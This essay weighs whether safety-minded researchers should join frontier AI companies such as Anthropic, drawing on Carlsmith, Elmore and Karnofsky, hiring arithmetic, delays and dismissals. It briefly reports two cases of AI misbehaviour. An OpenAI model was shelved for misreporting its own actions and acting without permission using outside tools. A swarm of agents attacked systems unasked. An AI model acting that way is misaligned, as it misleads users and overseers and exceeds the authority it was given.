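Carlsmith suspects that Anthropic may one day have to drop out of the race, and he wishes he were more confident that it would. Michael Dickens asked him what conditions would make that the right choice. Michaël Trazzi asked whether investors would replace Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, with someone who would maximise profits. As Trazzi understood it, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust controlled three of the five board seats in November 2024, so investors couldn't do this alone, but a large enough majority of shareholders might be able to change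 the trust first. If so, even if an employee convinced Amodei to drop out, shareholders might still be able to replace him.

Another reader said that many Anthropic employees seemed to share Carlsmith's views, but the company's lobbying didn't appear to reflect them. The reader wanted employees to question the policy team and speak up about what they believed. If this was right, it was discouraging for a new recruit, who would be joining many worried colleagues who hadn't yet changed the company's position.

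Greg Colbourn thought the whole post read as a justification for *not* working at Anthropic. The commenter calebp was more sympathetic. He thought many people with an Anthropic offer could do something more ambitious, but that outsiders don't know enough about a person's alternatives or how well they would fit into a team to judge their choice.

### "You will be corrupted"

When Shapira brought up Carlsmith's move to Anthropic in *Holly Elmore exposes AI doom enablers*, Elmore repeated that he was a sellout and added, "You don't get to be serious about safety and work at Anthropic."

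Elmore (2025) had made the general argument seven months before he moved, in *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*, where she told employees of frontier companies to wake up and quit. In 2016 she had thought it was worth trying to get safety-minded people into OpenAI, which was then small enough for them to shape its culture. She thinks ChatGPT ended that chance, because the companies then had a method that worked, a very valuable product and a race to win. She argues that one newcomer can't change a thousand-person company that has duties to its investors, and that the company will change the newcomer instead.

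A commenter called Jason thought two of her claims were worth considering even for people who reject her conclusion: that people underestimate how much money, power and prestige affect their judgement, and that they overestimate how much they influence others. He added that any influence one person has is influence someone else receives, so across any group the total exerted must equal the total received. Yet he suspects almost everyone believes they influence others more than others influence them. Individuals can still differ, since the head of a research team may influence hundreds of people. But a junior researcher in their first year is probably influenced by far more people than they influence.

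Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that he hadn't seen people inevitably become corrupt in these jobs. He thinks people who want policy jobs face stronger pressure to keep quiet about the danger of AI than people who deal with AI companies. He also thinks the pressure is a reason for some people, but not everyone, to keep their distance from the companies. He thought a recent Google DeepMind safety paper affected public debate far more than it would have if an unknown group had published it. Elmore considers such papers toothless and assumes that they don't guide Google's strategy.

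Elmore and Cotton-Barratt disagree most about what could stop a dangerous race. Elmore thinks countries can agree to stop, as they have with nuclear weapons, and that alignment researchers can't finish their work in time. She mainly wants the public to see training ever larger models as wrong, and she thinks safety staff at the companies make that message less clear. Cotton-Barratt thinks a pause would be harder to agree on than any past arms treaty because AI is so economically valuable. He expects a pause to require a big change first, such as near-agreement among scientists, and thinks company researchers could help bring that change about.

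Elmore's evidence that safety staff have little influence on AI companies is much stronger than her evidence that the companies corrupt them. OpenAI's treatment of its safety teams suggests that they had little influence, but several of their senior members resigned over what the company was doing, so it doesn't suggest that the company had corrupted them. Jacob Coxon also still feared human extinction when he left Anthropic. But someone whose worries faded after two years on a good salary would have had no reason to resign or write an open letter, so we can't tell from the public record how often that happens.

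### Would the others race on?

Holden Karnofsky, whose family has a large stake in Anthropic, made the best-known case for joining a frontier AI company in a July 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He thinks many people in AI don't want to slow down at all. Some don't believe in the danger, and some might accept a 10% chance of destroying the world for a 10% chance of owning the most successful business in history. He says people who find his job unethical wrongly assume that every company would like to slow down and races only because the others do. He agrees that if this were true, anyone who raced would be part of the problem. But he expects that if Anthropic gave up, its competitors would be delighted and would find it easier to hire.

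Robert Wiblin asked whether the others would slow down even a little. Karnofsky answered that AI progress as a whole would slow, mainly because people who work on capabilities for the sake of safety would stop doing so. If everyone in the world who shares his fears stayed away from AI companies, he would expect progress to slow slightly. Although he would like AI to move more slowly, he thinks the world would be worse off overall, because the delay would be too short to make up for the loss of safety work.

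It is hard to say how short it would be. If Richard Ngo is right that alignment researchers did much to develop GPT-3, ChatGPT and Gopher, their absence in those years could have mattered a lot. Anthropic is also a bigger part of the industry now than when Wiblin called it one of perhaps five leading companies. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, grants that a company does more to move others towards better practices when it leads, and that its leading also speeds up the whole field.

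Karnofsky's argument is also about companies, but most people can decide only what they do themselves. Anthropic will stay at the frontier whether or not one more person joins, so anyone considering a job there has to ask what difference they would make.

### The next-best candidate

Suppose that Anthropic has one vacancy on a safety team. The best applicant would do 10 units of useful safety work a year and the runner-up would do 8. If the best applicant takes the job, the company gains only the difference of 2 units. But a company with two good applicants sometimes finds the money for both. If there is a 30% chance of this, the extra application is worth another 0.3 × 8 units:

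(10 − 8) + 0.3 × 8 = 4.4

The same sum works for a job in product engineering, except that the units now measure how much the engineer speeds the company up. If the best applicant adds 10 and the runner-up 9, the result is 3.7 units of acceleration:

(10 − 9) + 0.3 × 9 = 3.7

Most of the effect in both examples comes from the larger pool of talent. "Someone else would do it anyway" is therefore a poor defence for joining a company that is growing quickly, because the company may well hire that other person as well.

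The more a recruit to a safety team outperforms the runner-up for the job, the more good they do. In product work, outperforming the runner-up does more harm in the eyes of someone who fears acceleration, so the most talented engineers are the least able to excuse themselves by saying that someone else would have done the job just as well. Someone who trusts Anthropic to handle AI better than its competitors would count the 3.7 units as a benefit, at least to the extent that Anthropic gets ahead without the whole industry speeding up.

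The recruit also gives up other work. If the safety researcher would otherwise have done 5 units of work at a nonprofit that can't find anyone else, the move is a net loss of 0.6 units (4.4 − 5). But if the company rejects the runner-up, which happens 70% of the time, and they then do 4 units of safety work elsewhere, the move is a net gain of 2.2 units (4.4 + 0.7 × 4 − 5). Whether the move does any good in this example depends on what the runner-up does instead.

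The example also leaves out what the two applicants believe. Jason asked Elmore whether the companies would get worse if EAs left and people who cared less took their jobs. She said almost nothing would change inside the companies, because the EAs there weren't influencing them. She also said the movement outside would become clearer and less impotent.

Another commenter was surprised that the companies would pay so much to people who weren't helping them. Will Aldred explained that someone can fail to make a company safer and still help it build a profitable product. High pay also suggests that at least some recruits are hard to replace, since a company that could easily find someone just as good would have little reason to pay so much. This makes safety researchers look more valuable and product engineers look more harmful.

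Carlsmith is probably hard to replace. He thought his background made him especially suited to work on Claude's character, and few philosophers have written as much about how AI systems might deceive or overpower people. For the same reason, his departure was probably a bigger loss than most to Open Philanthropy and to the debate outside the companies. He acknowledged that Anthropic may already employ too much of the field's talent and said he was "biting the bullet" on making that worse.

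Companies can also reassign people after they join. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company has moved more than 100 technical staff from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models) to projects such as alignment. An engineer who took a pretraining job in the spring may therefore have been doing safety work by the winter. The company could also move people from safety work to pretraining.

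### A cancelled release and three dismissals

Two events at OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 give opposite impressions of how much its safety staff can do. On 28 September the company confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. It said the model wasn't quite safe enough (Ray 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Researchers had raised the concerns during internal testing (Zeff 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done, and it continued tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

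This is the clearest recent case of a company making a costly decision after work by its safety staff. Someone had to design the tests, notice the problem and report it before the company gave up a release that was days or weeks away. But the staff may not have had to persuade anyone. A model that lies about its work and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, and executives unconcerned about extinction might have cancelled it for that reason. The delay was also fairly short, as OpenAI announced a later model in November in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

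Eleven days after it cancelled the release, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the company accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information. The three dispute this and say that OpenAI put its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

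Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, because the evidence is presumably the sensitive information. But the three researchers also said they feared the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because the remaining employees can't check it either, and people who are unsure what they are allowed to say tend to hold back even when they could speak.

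The two events are consistent. OpenAI may welcome it when researchers report a model's faults to managers, but object when they discuss the company with outsiders. If so, its staff can influence individual releases much more easily than they can help outsiders hold the company to account.

### A six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest, so that it could improve the model's alignment and protect it better from theft. He said that no incident had prompted the decision, and called six weeks a very substantial delay in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the relevant passage.

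Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which models how quickly AI might advance, think Anthropic's six-week delay of one large training run will make little difference to when AI becomes dangerous. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives a median estimate that the delay will push that date back by two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic has not stopped the research that improves later models, so it will still make most of the progress it would have made in those six weeks.

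Amodei also promised that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new model to help develop the next one. This promise is less dramatic, but Lifland thinks it could matter more. Lifland's modeling suggests that if the company kept this up while AI was taking over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. With the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require, the delays would be about two months for research and three and a half to five months for office work. Lifland would prefer to stop AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown.

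A commenter called Archimedes wondered whether the delay was safety-washing, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and been about to spend the time on later stages of training anyway. Jacob Young answered that if the company were racing ahead under cover of the announcement, someone inside would surely blow the whistle. If he is right, safety-minded staff are useful even when they have no influence on the decision, because their presence makes it riskier for the company to lie about it. This works only if they are willing to speak up, so Anthropic's staff have a reason to care about the dismissals at OpenAI.

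There are some signs that employees may have brought about the delay. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement in which they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research. The signatories include Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Two months later, Amodei called for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), borrowing the statement's title and linking to it.

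But Amodei gave two other reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mostly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. And in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The employees were watching the same events, so they and Amodei could have reached similar conclusions independently. His account of the swarm's behaviour links to an investigation by METR, so an outside group may have influenced him as much as his own staff did. It is plausible that employees influenced the delay, but so far this is an assumption.

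Amodei, a safety researcher who ended up running a company, is the clearest example of influence. His career is evidence that someone who worries about AI can change what a company does by leading it. It is much weaker evidence that the five-hundredth person to join could change it, because that person would need to persuade him.

In his November essay, Amodei describes one way ordinary recruits might matter. He says that many people have joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice, though he gives no figures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that someone who wants to fit in at Anthropic may praise the practice just to get the job, and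 that the other company will then overrate how much recruits care about it.

If Amodei is right, a recruit can have this effect before starting work, and so could someone who turned down every frontier company and told each one why.

### Savings, friends, red lines and equity

People who join can try to protect their judgement. Jason suggested that they live on much less than they earn, keep friends and support outside the company, say publicly what would make them leave, and plan how to check whether the job is changing their views. He offered these as questions and was open to the answer that none of them works. Neither Jason nor Carlsmith, who intends to use several of these measures, cited any test of them, so for now the case for them is mostly common sense.

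Savings are the simplest way for employees to stay able to resign on principle. Suppose two colleagues each take home $220,000 a year after tax. One spends $80,000 and saves $140,000, so each year of work covers another year and nine months without a job. The other spends $200,000 and saves enough for about five weeks. The first can afford to quit, but savings don't make it any easier to give up the next few million dollars they would earn by staying.

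Some of Carlsmith's readers thought that working with colleagues who all believe the same things might distort his judgement more than money would. To counter this, he plans to stay in touch with people who hold a variety of views on AI. He also published his main beliefs before he joined, so others can see if they change, but he didn't rule out learning things that would bring his views closer to his colleagues'. Outsiders also have to be willing to stay friends with employees. Elmore has said that she won't be friends with anyone who works for an AI company, though they can still contact her for help leaving. If other critics did the same, employees would hear mainly from people who approve of their jobs.

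Written conditions for quitting work best when someone else can tell whether they have been met. Carlsmith named one that comes close when he said he would treat being unable to do roughly the public writing he wants to as a strong reason to leave. He also said he would admit it and go if he decided joining had been a mistake, but the most likely reason for him to leave is that he could do better work elsewhere. Neither he nor Karnofsky has named a level of capability at which Anthropic should stop. Karnofsky told Wiblin that if he ran a company, he would stop in response to an AI that was powerful enough to do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. In less clear cases, he would first ask what a pause could achieve. That is a reasonable way to run a company, but it's hard to use as a red line because someone can nearly always argue that a pause would achieve little.

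The sharpest disagreement was over equity. One of Carlsmith's readers thought that someone who helps judge Claude's character should not stand to lose a fortune if the judgement is that further training is unsafe. An Anthropic employee who holds shares replied that they had hardly ever thought about the shares' value when arguing for something that would cost the company money. Others pointed out that people don't notice everything that influences them. The employee accepted this, but thought friends, status and the fear of hurting people's feelings affected them far more than the shares did.

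Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real but decided to accept the equity for now. He could give some of it away, and he also wanted security for himself, help for his family and the freedom to fund his own projects later. He promised to keep thinking about it. He also argued that if only safety staff were asked to refuse equity, they would earn much less than their colleagues in capabilities work, which would give researchers who care about both safety and money a reason to choose capabilities. Paying safety staff the same amount in cash would avoid this, but he noted that people can also fear losing a salary.

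Another reader thought that owning shares could even help an employee in arguments inside the company. An employee who says "this will cost me money too" may persuade colleagues who would ignore someone with nothing to lose. Owning shares probably makes an employee less persuasive to the public, since many people already suspect that talk of extinction is a way to advertise AI.

Pledging shares to charity doesn't fully remove the conflict of interest. According to one employee, Anthropic adds three dollars for every dollar that some early staff donate, on up to half of their equity. With that match, $1 million of pledged shares is worth $4 million to charities. If the match moves with the share price, a pause that cuts the price by 20% would cost those charities $800,000. A generous employee might find that harder to accept than a loss of their own. Selling the shares early and donating the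 cash would avoid the problem, and that should be easier now that Anthropic is a public company.

Researchers could test whether any of these safeguards helps. People with an offer from a frontier company could write down, before they decide, how likely they think a catastrophe is and what would make them resign. A researcher would seal the answers and, two years later, put the same questions to those who joined and those who declined. If the joiners had become much less worried than the others, that would support Elmore, although people who were already changing their minds may be more likely to accept. To test a single safeguard, a fellowship could randomly assign half of its graduates who are about to join a company to an outside adviser, who would reread their conditions for resigning with them every few months and ask whether the company had met any.
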